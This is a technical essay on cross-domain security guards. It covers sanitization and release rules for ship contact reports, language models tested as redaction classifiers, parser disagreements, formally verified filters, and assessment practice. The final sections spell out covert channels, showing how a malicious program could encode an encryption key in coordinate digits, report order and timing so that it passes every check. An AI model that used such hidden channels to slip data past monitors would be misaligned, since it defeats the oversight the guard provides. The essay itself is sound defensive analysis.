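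The three release rules check only the finished report, so they can't establish that the sanitizer changed it accurately. A longitude of 15100 would also pass, although it puts the ship about 10 kilometers from its true position. If a faulty rule had changed WARSHIP to UNKNOWN instead of deleting the contact, the report would still pass, and the ally would learn of a ship that should have been withheld under the guidance. A release rule on the finished message works well when any breach would be visible in that message, as a remark would be.

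### Why a separate check helps

Suppose the operator types 10 instead of 100 in the rounding rule. The freighter's longitude becomes 14980, and the ally could place the ship about ten times more precisely from east to west than the guidance allows. The latitude would still be 35900, which looks properly rounded, so someone glancing at the output might miss the error. The output guard refuses the report because 14980 is not a multiple of 100. Staff then see the blocked message and can trace it to the faulty rule.

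A mistake in the release rules is harder to spot. If the operator forgets the rule about multiples of 100, the sanitizer still rounds every position, so nothing leaks and nobody gets a warning that the site has lost its second check. The missing rule becomes dangerous only when the sanitizer also fails, perhaps months later. To find the mistake earlier, somebody has to test the output guard with reports that a working sanitizer would never produce.

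Separating the processor from the output guard also makes the system easier to evaluate. The processor makes a copy of the message for each group of recipients, stores values, and applies rules that can trigger further rules. The output guard has the simpler job of checking one finished message. If the release rules covered everything that must not get out, an examiner could ignore the processor when judging secrecy, because no fault in it could release a forbidden message. The processor would then affect only how much useful information reached the ally. In practice the release rules are unlikely to be that complete, but they give the examiner a much shorter list to start with.

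Brown and colleagues argue that a computer earns more trust than a person at a sanitizing terminal because it performs the task exactly the same way every time and never gets distracted. This consistency is an advantage over tired operators, but it also means that the computer will keep applying a wrong rule without pausing over an odd result. An error in a rule affects every report until somebody finds it, whereas an operator who misreads the guidance once spoils only one report.

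Both rule sets therefore come under two-person control: one person initiates a change and a second approves it. A single dishonest operator cannot quietly remove the rule on warships, and the second person may catch a 10 that should be 100. Approval is more useful when rules are short and refer to closed fields, because the second person can check the number against the guidance in a few seconds. The application describes this control for release rules and, "generally", for the order of the sanitization tasks. It does not mention two-person control for the format specifications, although a careless change there could let unexpected data into the system.

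### Errors that both checks share

Operators write the sanitization rules and the release rules from the same guidance, so the two sets are consistent and the output guard rarely blocks a correctly sanitized message. But if the guidance is wrong, both sets will be wrong in the same way. Two-person control won't catch the error, because the approver also checks each rule against that guidance.

This could happen with the freighter. The guidance limits the precision of a position but not how often reports may go out. If the site sends one every minute, the ship, heading almost due west at 17 knots, travels about half a kilometer between reports. The reports give its longitude as 15000 until, after about six minutes, the ship crosses 14950 and the rounded value drops to 14900. The ally then knows the ship's longitude to within about half a kilometer, although the rounding was supposed to leave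 an uncertainty of about nine kilometers. Because the reports also include the exact course and speed, the ally can keep calculating the longitude with similar precision for as long as the ship holds its course.

Each of these reports obeys the rounding rule and passes all the release rules, and the site has applied the guidance correctly. Removing the time field would barely help, since the ally can see when each report arrives. The guidance would have to allow fewer reports or require coarser courses and speeds, and the operators would then have to change both rule sets. A second team might have noticed the problem if it had written its release rules directly from the policy's purpose, which is to hide how good the sensor is. But its rules would also conflict with the sanitizer's more often, and the site would have to deal with more blocked messages.

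The sender's classification label is another shared weakness, because the system determines an incoming message's level from the sensitivity labels in it. If an analyst labels a top secret report as secret, the processor may handle it incorrectly, and a release rule that relies on the same label can't detect the error.

### Which messages suit automatic release

Brown and colleagues claim only that the system can ensure quick and proper sanitization "in some cases". Paragraph 36 of the application says the system is best suited to cases where the message formats are well defined and controlled, the system can simply remove any free text from the outgoing message, and the rules on classification and the formatted fields are well defined and understood.

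The contact report meets the condition on format, as anyone can confirm by reading its schema. The receiver can decide whether it meets the condition on free text, and in this case a headquarters can plot a freighter without the remarks. It is much harder to establish whether people understand the classification rules well enough. The guidance on rounding seemed clear until somebody considered a series of reports and found the flaw.

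Many useful messages fail the condition on free text. An analyst's written summary is almost entirely free text, so deleting it would leave the receiver with an empty form. Images pose a similar problem. The application describes two ways to handle files in NITF, a standard format for military imagery, some of which exceed two gigabytes. In one design, the system sets aside every element above a certain size and applies its rules to the remaining text and numbers. In the other, the processor builds a new image file and the output guard reads it again, but the picture stays on disk as an element that the rules cannot interpret. Neither design determines what the picture shows, and the U.S. Navy specifies a "reliable human reviewer" for messages of this kind.

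## What guards do with free text

Both of these remarks pass the contact report's schema:

```
MASTER TOLD THE PORT HE WILL DOCK ON FRIDAY
MASTER TOLD HIS WIFE HE WILL DOCK ON FRIDAY
```

Both remarks are 43 characters long and contain only capital letters and spaces. The first reveals no secret, because captains routinely tell ports when they will arrive. The second suggests that somebody is listening to the captain's private calls or knows his family. It contains no code name or classified term, so the reader has to infer the secret.

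A schema author could ban the word WIFE, but an officer could then write that the master had phoned home. The ban would also stop a harmless remark about a family waving from the quay. The remark about the master's call is sensitive only because of facts outside the message. If a newspaper had interviewed the wife that morning, the ally would learn nothing about secret sources from it. Rules on length, characters and patterns apply only to the text of the message, so they cannot take the interview into account.

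### What each option loses

A site can handle the remark in roughly five ways:

| Option | What the ally receives | What the site loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | A report without a remark | The arrival day, even when it is harmless |
| Turn it into fields | Arrival day: FRI | Anything the format's author did not foresee |
| Search it for listed words | The whole remark, unless a word is on the list | Secrets that ordinary words imply |
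| Send it to a reviewer | Whatever the reviewer approves | Time, and consistency between reviewers |
| Take the file apart and rebuild it | The same sentence in a simpler file | Formatting, and any secret in the sentence |

Deleting the text works well if the receiver can act without it, and Radiant Mercury can do this with a single rule. If allies often need arrival days, the format's author can add a closed field for the day. The ally then learns about Friday without seeing the words that exposed the source. Somebody still has to copy the day out of the remark, and developers of AI agents sometimes have a language model do this. Even the day alone may expose the source if only the captain's family could have known it.

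In *Infoscraps*, Czerniak (2025) proposes a compromise in which each piece of text carries labeled values, so that a computer can apply classification rules to the labels. The text itself can still contain anything, and the rules work only if the labels are right. The guidance behind the labels may also be unclear. Former Air Force security director Winston Beauchamp complained in a 2025 talk that some classification guides could make the same document either unclassified or top secret, according to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*.

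Word lists work best on code names and classification markings, which have few innocent uses. They miss the remark about the captain's wife because every word in it is ordinary.

The U.S. Navy leaves this kind of judgment to the "reliable human reviewer" Radiant Mercury needs for nonstandard messages. Unformatted data goes through what the Navy calls the Information Review Process. The Navy's 2012 exhibit does not explain what makes a reviewer reliable or how often reviewers make mistakes. A person may notice what the captain's wife implies, but reading every page is slow, and Beauchamp argued that the practice does not scale.

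### An early attempt to automate the analyst

The US Air Force tried to automate part of this work around 1990. *Knowledge Based Multi-Level Secure Network Technology* (Housman and Fuentez, 1993) describes an expert system, a program meant to sanitize intelligence reports for battlefield commanders by applying rules collected from human specialists. The team studied analysts at a center in Boerfink, West Germany, who prepared such reports for NATO. The analysts first checked the written rules, then weighed how sensitive the information was, how much NATO needed it, and whether it had suitable "cover", meaning a less sensitive source that could plausibly have produced it.

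Three of the seven kinds of messages the analysts received were narrative text. The team wanted software that could read such text and extract who did what, where, when and why, but its survey of commercial tools found none that met the specification. Most of the language programs turned typed questions into database queries, while the search tools found phrases without analyzing grammar or meaning. One more flexible product looked usable, but a developer would first have had to build a dictionary and grammar of military jargon for it. The finished prototype took only formatted messages, of two types called TACREP and TACELINT. It processed them in these steps:

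1. A parser copies the message's contents into a case folder.
2. Need rules work out which commanders have an interest in the information.
3. Sensitivity rules decide whether anyone may sanitize it at all.
4. Coverage rules look for a plausible cover. The program searches a table for units with similar sensors and checks which of them were in the area at the time.
5. Method rules determine what to delete, round or replace, and the program fills in a template for the outgoing message.
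6. An analyst reviews the result and releases it to a guard, which checks the classification and data again.

In this design, the coverage rules deal with implication. If a secret sensor finds a ship while a patrol aircraft is nearby, the ally can assume that the aircraft saw it. The program can check whether an aircraft was nearby because the case folder stores time and position as separate values. It could not check the captain's remark this way without first recognizing that the remark describes a private conversation.

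The team tested the prototype in August 1990 and again in February and March 1993. In the final test, at the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, the prototype received messages from a simulated high-side computer, sanitized them and sent them to a simulated guard. The test cases checked functions, such as whether an administrator could change a rule or an analyst could release a message. Housman and Fuentez do not report how many messages the system sanitized correctly. They acknowledge that, "due to time limitations", the team did not develop and test all the message sets needed to find out whether the rules for formatted messages were complete. The project never handled narrative text because it lacked a parser.

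Housman and Fuentez nonetheless planned to remove people in stages, first the analyst and then the senior officer who approved each release. They would consider the system ready to run alone if the officer stopped refusing messages. The lack of refusals would have been weak evidence, because an officer who has approved hundreds of good messages may read the next one less carefully.

### Language models as judges

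Language models can now read narrative text, which the tools of 1990 could not, but using them in a guard also requires knowing how often they misjudge it. Governments do not publish classified text, so public tests use substitutes.

In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) had models search 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers for those that the government may withhold under freedom-of-information law because they show officials deliberating before a decision. Human annotators had marked 1,291 such sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost commercial model, found 81 percent of them when asked a simple question, but only 55 percent of its flags were correct. Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough for an agency to run on its own hardware, found 80 percent, and 54 percent of its flags were correct, when given worked examples and step-by-step instructions. By these figures,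 each model missed about 250 sensitive sentences and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

Larger models might do better, as might models given the rest of the document. Recognizing an official's opinion may also well be easier than protecting a source, since opinions have typical wording. Larooij and Graus counted six kinds of telltale words, such as "I" and "recommend", in sentences that all eight of their prompting methods had classified correctly. At least two kinds appeared in 92 percent of the deliberative sentences, but also in 30 percent of the others. A remark that exposes a source need not contain any such words.

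Adding a second model as a critic, and a third as a judge to settle disagreements, made the local model worse. The share of sensitive sentences it found under step-by-step instructions fell from 75 to 48 percent, because the critic's output often led the judge to clear a sentence that the first model had rightly flagged. Radiant Mercury's output guard avoids this problem because it can refuse the sanitizer's output but cannot overturn a refusal. Two language models could work the same way if either could block a message alone. The second model could then not reduce the number of leaks caught, although it would probably add false alarms.

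Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, reports higher scores. He trained a model on 78,358 examples, more than half of them generated by GPT-4, and it sorted 95.0 percent of 1,000 test documents correctly into seven categories. Commercial models given the same prompt scored between 75.4 and 79.9 percent. But the test documents were synthetic, including all 100 in the "confidential" category. The model scored 93.8 percent on a second test of 500 documents from public datasets, which included no confidential documents. Overall accuracy also counts mistaking a bank record for a medical one the same as calling a secret document safe, which is the error that matters most to a guard.

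The US State Department has tested a classifier, an older kind of model that sorts text without generating any, on real release decisions. The department trained it on past decisions about diplomatic cables, which it chose partly because they are "uniformly structured", according to its *AI Pilot Results* (2024). *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the department then used the model to review cables from 1998. The model scored each cable from 0 to 1, marking those below 0.10 for release and those above 0.90 for withholding. People read everything in between, and also checked every cable marked for withholding and a sample of those marked for release.

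In the second round of checks, reviewers agreed with 99.5 percent of 2,037 decisions to release. Even 0.5 percent disagreement matters because the department withheld only about 2 percent of all the cables. The model had marked 91 percent for release, so if every disagreement was the model's mistake, it would wrongly release about 45 cables in every 10,000, compared with about 200 that the department withheld. Some of the mistakes may have been the reviewers'. They agreed with only 58.1 percent of the model's decisions to withhold, which Stehle and colleagues attribute to reviewers misreading the guidance. The cables were also 25 years old, and wrongly releasing a current report could do more harm.

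Intelligence agencies are exploring similar tools. ARLIS (2024), a US laboratory for intelligence and security research, said that declassification must remain "inherently human-centric". According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), ARLIS was still testing models on real data in May 2025 to see which were suitable, and the CIA demonstrated several tools of its own that July. The report contains no error rates for the ARLIS models or the CIA tools.

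### What a one percent error rate means at a guard

Suppose a guard handles 10,000 free-text messages a day, of which 100 are sensitive. Suppose also that a classifier catches 99 percent of the sensitive messages and wrongly stops 1 percent of the harmless ones, which is much better than either model did in Larooij and Graus's test.

| | Stopped | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sensitive messages | 99 | 1 |
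| 9,900 harmless messages | 99 | 9,801 |

The guard leaks one sensitive message a day, or 365 a year. Reviewers have to examine the 198 messages it stops each day, half of which are harmless. This is far less work than reading all 10,000. Whether one leak a day is acceptable depends on what leaks and how many sensitive messages the reviewers would have missed themselves. With the error rates of the local model in Larooij and Graus's test, the same traffic would produce 20 leaks and about 2,700 false alarms a day.

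A site can make the classifier stricter, which usually means fewer leaks but more false alarms. But all of these figures were measured on messages from ordinary senders. A malicious sender can reword a message until it passes, especially if he has a copy of the classifier to practice on, so a 99 percent catch rate on ordinary traffic may be a poor guide to how well the guard would stop him.

A schema check has no such error rate, even against a sender who has studied the code, but it checks only the format of a message. If all 100 sensitive messages were sensitive only because of remarks that fit the schema, the check would classify the format of all 10,000 messages correctly and still let all 100 secrets through.

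### Documents and images

Some guards are approved for files full of free text. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* announces that the NSA office overseeing cross-domain solutions has added the system of the same name to its baseline list after months of laboratory assessment. The system accepts Microsoft Office and PDF files as well as structured data such as XML, and sites can use it for traffic up to top secret.

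One common way to make such files safer is to take them apart and rebuild them. One program extracts the text and pictures from the sender's file into a simple format. A small checker verifies that the result follows that format, and another program writes a new file from it. If a malicious file takes over the first program, the attacker still has to get past the checker.

The new file omits macros, which are small programs inside a document, and any deleted paragraphs that the word processor had kept. It can also omit the author's name and the location a camera stored with a photograph. Recipients may lose things they wanted, such as working spreadsheet formulas or a valid digital signature.

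Rebuilding a file does not change what a reader can learn from it. The sentence about the captain's wife passes through the guard word for word, and a rebuilt photograph of the freighter can still show where the camera was and how much detail it could capture. Rebuilding is therefore most useful for files coming up from the low side, where hostile code is the main worry. For files going down, a site still needs a person to judge the text and pictures, or a rule that keeps them on the high side.

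## Testing the parser, the rules and the installation

If a site deletes all free text and sends only contact reports made of closed fields, the guard can check every part of the message. Whether anyone should trust the installation still depends on four conditions. The first concerns the parser, the part of the guard that turns raw text into named values.

| Condition | How it could fail | How to find the fault |
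|---|---|---|
| The parser accepts exactly the specified messages | It accepts a course of 412 | Tests on both sides of every limit, or a proof |
| The receiver reads each message as the guard read it | The guard finds an empty remark, but the ally's screen displays a full one | Giving both programs the same messages |
| The rules match the guidance | Someone typed 10 instead of 100 in the rounding rule | Tests by someone who works from the guidance |
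| Nothing goes around the guard | A maintenance cable joins the two networks | Inspection of the site |

### When two parsers disagree

A sender could write the freighter's report with two remarks fields:

```json
{"track": 147, "category": "CARGO", "lat": 35900, "lon": 15000,
 "time": "041530Z", "course": 275, "speed": 17,
 "remarks": "TIP FROM OUR MAN IN THE PORT OFFICE", "remarks": ""}
```

If the guard's parser keeps the last value, it finds an empty remark, and the report passes every release rule. If the guard then forwards the sender's original text and the ally's parser keeps the first value, the tip appears on the ally's screen. Even if both parsers keep the last value, the tip still leaks because it is in the forwarded text. In a message coming up from the low side, an attacker could include one speed of 17, which the guard checks, and another with 300 digits, which crashes the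 plotting software.

The same kind of disagreement has undermined secure web connections. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on certificates, the signed files that browsers use to verify a website's identity. The attacker requests a certificate for a name consisting of PayPal's address, a nul character and the attacker's own domain, in that order. The certificate authority reads the whole name, checks it against the applicant's credentials and signs the certificate. A vulnerable browser stops reading at the nul character and treats the certificate as PayPal's.

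The remedy is again to check the parsed values and write a new message from them. A guard that refuses repeated names would reject the report above before writing the new message. Even if the guard allowed repeated names, the rewriting would remove the tip, because the parser kept only the empty remark.

There should be only one way to write the new message, so that the receiver's parser has no choices to make. *CBCL* (2026), which describes a message language for software agents, uses such a form for signatures. It puts each string's length before the string and fixes the spacing, so messages with the same structure always produce the same bytes. The project also tests its parser, written in Rust, against a second parser that a tool extracted from machine-checked proofs. If the two differ on a message, that indicates a mistake in at least one of them or in the surrounding code.

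Rewriting a report does not ensure that the receiving software will interpret its values correctly. If the ally's software takes the speed to be in kilometers per hour instead of knots, it will display the freighter at about half its real speed, even if the guard wrote the number correctly. To catch such errors, someone has to send reports with known values through the guard and compare them with what appears on the ally's screen.

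### Why simple formats are easier to trust

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, applies the mathematics of formal languages to input checking. A formal language is a precisely defined set of strings, such as all valid contact reports. *LangSec*, a short statement of the approach, asks developers to first describe a program's valid inputs as such a set.

Sassaman, Bratus and colleagues distinguish three properties of a good parser. A parser is sound if it accepts only messages in the language, complete if it accepts all of them, and terminating if it always finishes. In a guard, an unsound parser can leak a secret or admit an attack, and an incomplete one can block a warning that the ally needs.

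Such a parser is harder to build for some formats than for others. A position line with a fixed sequence of fields is a regular language, which a program can check one character at a time with a finite table of states. General JSON lets braces nest to any depth, so its parser also needs a stack to track open braces. Formats in which one field gives the length of another are harder still. Sassaman and colleagues point out that most network protocols and many file formats have such fields.

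The type of format also determines whether we can be sure that two parsers accept the same messages. For regular languages, and for nested formats that a parser can read without guessing, a procedure can determine whether any two grammars describe the same set of messages. For more complex grammars the problem is undecidable, which means no program can answer it correctly for every pair. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid such formats, because no amount of testing or patching is likely to make up for choosing one.

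This result matters somewhat less for guards than it may seem. It rules out a general method, but someone might still prove that two particular parsers agree. If a guard limits the length of messages, there are only finitely many to check, so the problem is decidable in principle, though a computer might never check them all. A proof that two parsers accept the same messages would not have helped with the freighter's two remarks, because both parsers accepted the report but took different values from it.

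The practical advice is sounder. It is to keep the format as simple as the task allows and to build both parsers from the same grammar. Sassaman and colleagues give the example of Dejector, a tool that blocks malicious database queries. It uses the grammar of the database it protects, so the two should parse queries the same way, but it has to change whenever the database's parser does. Several other tools tried to block such queries with finite tables of states, but Sassaman and colleagues found nested expressions in the database's grammar that such tables cannot parse.

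### Filters with machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible message, including those that no tester thought to try. Engineers at Collins Aerospace, a US avionics company, have built message filters with such proofs, in recent years under DARPA's Cyber-Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) program. *High-Performance Regular Expression Processing for Cross-Domain Systems with High Assurance Requirements* (2014) reports that an earlier stage of the work began when a customer asked to use regular expressions, the patterns that also appear in JSON Schema, to define precisely which data could cross between domains.

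Hardin, Slind and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis of Verified Architectural Components for Critical Systems*, place a filter between a drone's radio and its flight planner. They build it as follows:

1. The designer states the limits on each coordinate: latitude from −90 to 90, longitude from −180 to 180, and altitude from 0 to 15,000.
2. The tools translate these limits into a regular expression and prove that a coordinate obeys the limits exactly when its encoded form matches the expression.
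3. The tools turn the expression into a table of states and generate a program that uses it.
4. A compiler with its own proof of correctness converts the program into machine code.

The main theorem covers messages of up to 256 bytes, including a zero byte that marks the end. It shows that the filter forwards exactly the messages that match the expression, and that it keeps running as long as the underlying system works. The filter cuts each message at the first zero byte and forwards only the part it has checked, so the trick with PayPal's name would not work on it.

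The proof has gaps, most of which Hardin and colleagues point out. Under the compiler's guarantee, the program may still stop if it runs out of memory, although the filter shouldn't need more memory as it runs. The team had not connected its proofs to those of seL4, the small operating-system core on which the filter runs. The regular expressions also can't handle general JSON or XML, or formats in which one field's validity depends on another.

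A larger problem is that the limits in the drone example allow every latitude and longitude on Earth. Hardin and colleagues worry that an attacker could use bad coordinates to send the drone into hostile territory, but their filter would correctly pass a well-formed coordinate over an enemy base. To stop it, the designer would have to specify where the drone may fly, and a proof about the code can't determine that.

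*Specifying Message Formats with Contiguity Types* (Slind, 2021) extends the method to messages in which an earlier field determines the structure of a later one. For example, a field might give the number of entries in a list, and the designer can require that number to be at most eight before the program reads the list. Slind proved that his core algorithm is sound but had not yet proved that it is complete. Soundness matters more for secrecy because a sound filter will not let a malformed message through, though it might refuse a good one if it is incomplete.

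Slind's team described most of the messages in OpenUxAS, an Air Force software system for drones, and tested the resulting filters in its simulator. To do this, they extended the algorithm beyond the version covered by the proof. The filters kept up with the system in real time, but Slind gives no figure for their speed. Parts of the messages can still contain arbitrary text. A report on a drone's state can include up to eight payload records, each with a list of names and values that are strings of variable length. The filter can verify that these strings are in the right place, but not that they are safe to release.

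The best speed figures come from filters that run directly on a chip. In *Achieving High Speed and High Assurance in a Hardware-Based Cross-Domain System*, Hardin and Slind (2015) calculated a rate of about 1.2 gigabits per second for a circuit with a clock running at 167 million ticks per second. The circuit checks one byte per tick, with one extra tick for every eight bytes. The rate came from calculation and simulation, but a later hardware test also exceeded the rate at which Gigabit Ethernet delivers data.

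Their demonstration filter shows how a correct program can enforce a loose rule. It checks log messages against a detailed pattern, but the pattern begins by accepting any text on the line up to a certain bracket. A sender could put a secret in that text, and even a perfect proof that the matching program is correct would not prevent this.

Newer tools can handle richer formats. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) presents a tool for CBOR, a binary relative of JSON, that generates code from schemas written in a language called CDDL. Its proofs show that the code reads and writes messages correctly and that the formats are nonmalleable, which means two different byte sequences can't represent the same value. A sender therefore can't choose between several ways of writing one number, as JSON allows with 17, 17.0 and 1.7e1. The CBOR library is competitive in speed and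 memory use with common unverified libraries.

### Assessment in the United States

Even with a complete proof of the filter, testers would still have to check the release rules, the settings and the cabling. The US government assesses guards against Raise the Bar, the NSA's requirements for the design, testing and use of cross-domain solutions. According to Adam, the NSA updates them every year to address new threats and newly found weaknesses. The requirements apply to all cross-domain solutions the government operates and to those developed for foreign military sales. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* directs readers to government networks for the documents, so most outsiders can't check a guard against the requirements.

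Adam's 2024 slides list several kinds of tests, including these:

| Test | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Full lab assessment | All features, including those the customer doesn't plan to use |
| Delta lab assessment | Every change since the previous test |
| Regression lab assessment | Fixes for problems found in a full or delta assessment |
| Rule-set test | The rules, as a separate item from the product |
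| Site assessment | The guard where it operates, or where staff configure it before installation |

A laboratory assessment takes six to nine months, according to *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, a guide by Owl Cyber Defense, which sells guards. Assessors try to break into the device and give it a technical risk rating. Officials consider this rating together with the sensitivity of the data and the risk posed by the partner on the other side. The site assessment then tests the guard while it is connected to the systems it will serve, and checks that it has the approved configuration.

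Testing rule sets separately makes sense because two sites can run the same product with different rules. Adam advises agencies to buy an existing product where they can, if necessary with new rule sets or schemas, and the laboratory's test of the product can't show whether those new rules are right. For the contact report, a tester could send reports with one ship of each category, positions just either side of a rounding boundary, and a remark consisting of a single space. The tester could also send a full day of reports on one ship and plot the output. This might have revealed how closely an ally could track the freighter despite the rounding, which no test of single messages would show.

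A site assessment should also look for routes that bypass the guard, such as a shared printer or a laptop that staff move between networks. Strict checks can make this problem worse. If the guard rejects too many legitimate files, people may start carrying them across on USB sticks, even though Adam lists less use of removable media among the reasons to install a cross-domain solution.

Adam wants operators to patch a guard regularly throughout its life, but changes to an approved product also have to go through the laboratory process. A site can delay a patch and keep running software with known flaws, or install it at once and risk running software that nobody has assessed. Hardin and Slind complained in 2015 that guards often ran on outdated operating systems, in many cases an old version of Linux. Delta assessments reduce the assessment work, but they depend on someone knowing everything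 that a change affects.

Agencies seldom publish how often their guards make mistakes in the field. Owl Cyber Defense describes the laboratory process as unusually opaque, and outsiders cannot learn from the approved list how many bad messages a guard let through during testing. A site can count the messages its guard refused, but a leak looks like any other release in the log. The public case for guards therefore rests on their design and on their having passed an assessment, with little data on how they perform in use.

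### What the platform contributes

A correct filter is useless if an attacker who takes over the guard's network software can send data around it. Adam therefore lists a trusted platform among the main differences between a cross-domain solution and a firewall.

Such a platform usually relies on separation, in which each program runs in its own compartment and exchanges data only through channels the designer has set up. *Turnstile* (2007) describes a Rockwell Collins guard built on a processor whose microcode enforces separation, with a formal proof. The guard's core runs apart from startup, auditing and health monitoring, so evaluators can analyze it on its own. The seL4 kernel enforces separation in software, also with formal proofs. In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, Cofer describes a gateway based on seL4 that monitors messages between wireless devices and the existing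 electronics of a military helicopter.

Separation alone is not enough to make a guard either. Hardin and colleagues note that it "does nothing to guard against attacks through the intended channels". If the remarks field may contain any text, a perfectly isolated filter will still deliver the tip from the port office.

Format explains why the same guard deserves more trust with position reports than with word-processor files, and it is reasonable to call format the basis for deciding which messages a guard may release automatically. But a strict format is no reason to trust a particular machine, and an attacker who can bypass the filter doesn't need to send a valid message. When two machines run the same filter on the same reports, any difference in assurance comes from the platform and how the site installed it.

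A simple format can also reduce how much of the platform people have to trust. In *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, Cliche, Brock and colleagues write that the usual approach, which uses virtual machines to keep the domains apart, depends on a "deep and complex chain of trust" down to the hardware. They propose using a configurable chip instead. The state table for a contact report is small enough to run on such a chip with no operating system beneath the check. But Glasswall, a security vendor, acknowledges that hardware can limit the processing of complex data structures, so it has software convert the data before a chip verifies the result.

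## Measuring what a valid message can still carry

Even after a site fixes every fault described in the previous section, a malicious program on the high side can send secrets out in messages that pass every check. The program's author only has to agree with a partner on the low side that certain permitted values have a second meaning. The site can't prevent this entirely, but it can calculate how much such a program could send and then reduce that amount.

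### Covert channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program's owner has to receive some information, at least a copy of the bill, and the program could encode the customer's data in the amount. Lampson wrote that restricting the form of the bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that cutting it to zero would take "more far-reaching measures". Format whitelisting restricts contact reports in much the same way.

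Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel. He reserved the term "covert channel" for effects "not intended for information transfer at all", such as how much the program slows down the computer. The US government later adopted a broader definition, which Gligor (1993) quotes in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. Under that definition, a covert channel is any communication channel that a process can use to transfer information in violation of the security policy. This includes the slowdown, the bill, and a contact report whose digits encode a secret. The guide also distinguishes storage channels, in which the receiver reads a value the sender has set, from timing channels, in which the receiver observes when something happens.

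Even a refusal can carry information. Millen (1987) gives the example of the error messages a computer gives when it denies access to a file. If a guard passes messages up from the low side, reports of successful or failed delivery would travel back down, and a program on the high side could signal by making deliveries fail. Isode therefore supports no delivery reports across the boundary, and its guard gives no reason when it rejects a message. This means senders don't learn when a message has failed to arrive, so staff on the receiving side have to deal with it.

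### Counting the valid messages

If a sender can choose freely among N valid messages, and the receiver can tell them all apart, one message can carry log₂ N bits. A choice between two messages carries one bit, and each doubling of the number adds another. When fields vary independently, the numbers of values multiply and the bits add up. For the contact report, the tight schema gives these figures:

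| Field | Permitted values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Track | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Category | 8 | 3.0 |
| Latitude | 180,001 | 17.5 |
| Longitude | 360,000 | 18.5 |
| Time | 44,640 | 15.4 |
| Course and speed together | 21,601 | 14.4 |
| All closed fields | | about 82 |
| Remarks | about 10^96 | about 319 |

Course and speed share a row because a stationary ship must have a course of 0. There are therefore 360 courses for each of the 60 nonzero speeds, plus one combination for a stationary ship.

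The remarks hold about four fifths of the 401-bit total. The three sanitization rules from the Radiant Mercury example empty the remarks, withhold warships and round positions to a tenth of a degree. Together they reduce the total to about 69 bits. The same arithmetic works for any closed field, including those in an AI agent's tool calls.

These figures are upper bounds, since few senders can choose every value freely. A program that reported a freighter in the Alps, or one doing 60 knots, would soon be noticed. The day normally has to be the current one, which removes about 5 bits and leaves 77 in the closed fields. Noise, meaning anything that alters the signal on the way, lowers the figure further. Gligor reports that other programs running on the same computer can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75 percent, but tells evaluators to assume no noise, because nobody can count on it being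 present when a spy uses the channel.

The bound applies only to the contents of a single message. A sender who can also choose when or whether to send it has more choices than the table lists.

### A key hidden in true reports

A much more constrained malicious program might have to report real ships, with the correct track number, category, time, course and speed, and no remarks. If it controlled only the last two digits of each coordinate, it would still have 100 × 100 = 10,000 choices, or 13.3 bits, per message. It could therefore send a 256-bit encryption key in 20 messages.

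To do this, the program cuts the key into pieces of 13 bits. Each piece is a number from 0 to 8191, which fits into four digits. The program puts the first two digits at the end of the latitude and the other two at the end of the longitude. If the first piece is 4071, the report on the freighter off Malta changes as follows:

| | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| True position | 35900 | 14983 |
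| Position the program sends | 35940 | 14971 |
| After rounding to the nearest 100 | 35900 | 15000 |
| After cutting off the last two digits | 35900 | 14900 |

The false position is less than 5 kilometers from the true one. If the guard forwards it unchanged, the partner reads off 40 and 71. Others have little reason to be suspicious, because the last digits of true positions look random too.

Rounding to a tenth of a degree destroys most of this signal, but the usual method, rounding to the nearest value, leaves a little. The program can choose any latitude from 35900 to 35999. The guard rounds the lower half of this range to 35900 and the upper half to 36000, so the program can decide whether the ally sees an odd number of tenths (359) or an even one (360). This carries one bit per coordinate, or two bits per message, so sending the key now takes 128 messages.

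If the guard cuts off the last two digits instead, every choice gives 35900 and 14900, so the choice can no longer carry information. The ally still learns the ship's position to within a tenth of a degree, but has to treat the reported point as a corner of the box rather than its center. Both methods satisfy the release rule that both coordinates must be multiples of 100, so an examiner has to read the sanitization rule to learn which one the site uses. The guard also has to cut the digits itself, because a malicious program could skip this step if the site left it to the sender's software.

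### Order, timing and omission

With the digits gone, the program can still choose the order of its reports, when it sends each one, and which ships to leave out.

Ten reports can go out in 3,628,800 different orders, which gives the program 21.8 bits, more than it could hide in the digits of one message. The eight JSON fields inside a report can also be arranged in 40,320 orders, which carry 15.3 bits. Rewriting each message in a single standard form removes the choice of field order but invalidates the sender's digital signature. To hide the order in which the reports were sent, the guard can collect them into a batch and sort them by their contents.

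Fiducia's *Covert Channels*, a code example for a language whose compiler checks how parts of a system may communicate, shuffles each batch at random instead of sorting it. Both methods hide the sender's order, but sorting is easier to verify. Anyone can confirm from the output that a batch is sorted, whereas a compromised guard could send a signal in an order that looks random. Fiducia's compiler confirms that data flows only one way, but it does not check the shuffling, which is in separate C code.

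If the program can delay each report by zero to nine whole minutes, it can send another 3.3 bits per report. The guard can prevent this by sending a batch of the same number of messages every ten minutes, using dummies to fill empty places. It would also have to limit the time field to the same ten-minute steps, since a program that sees a ship repeatedly could choose which minute's sighting to report. These measures make the ally's information older. At 17 knots, the freighter covers about 5 kilometers in ten minutes, and a warning might have to wait that long.

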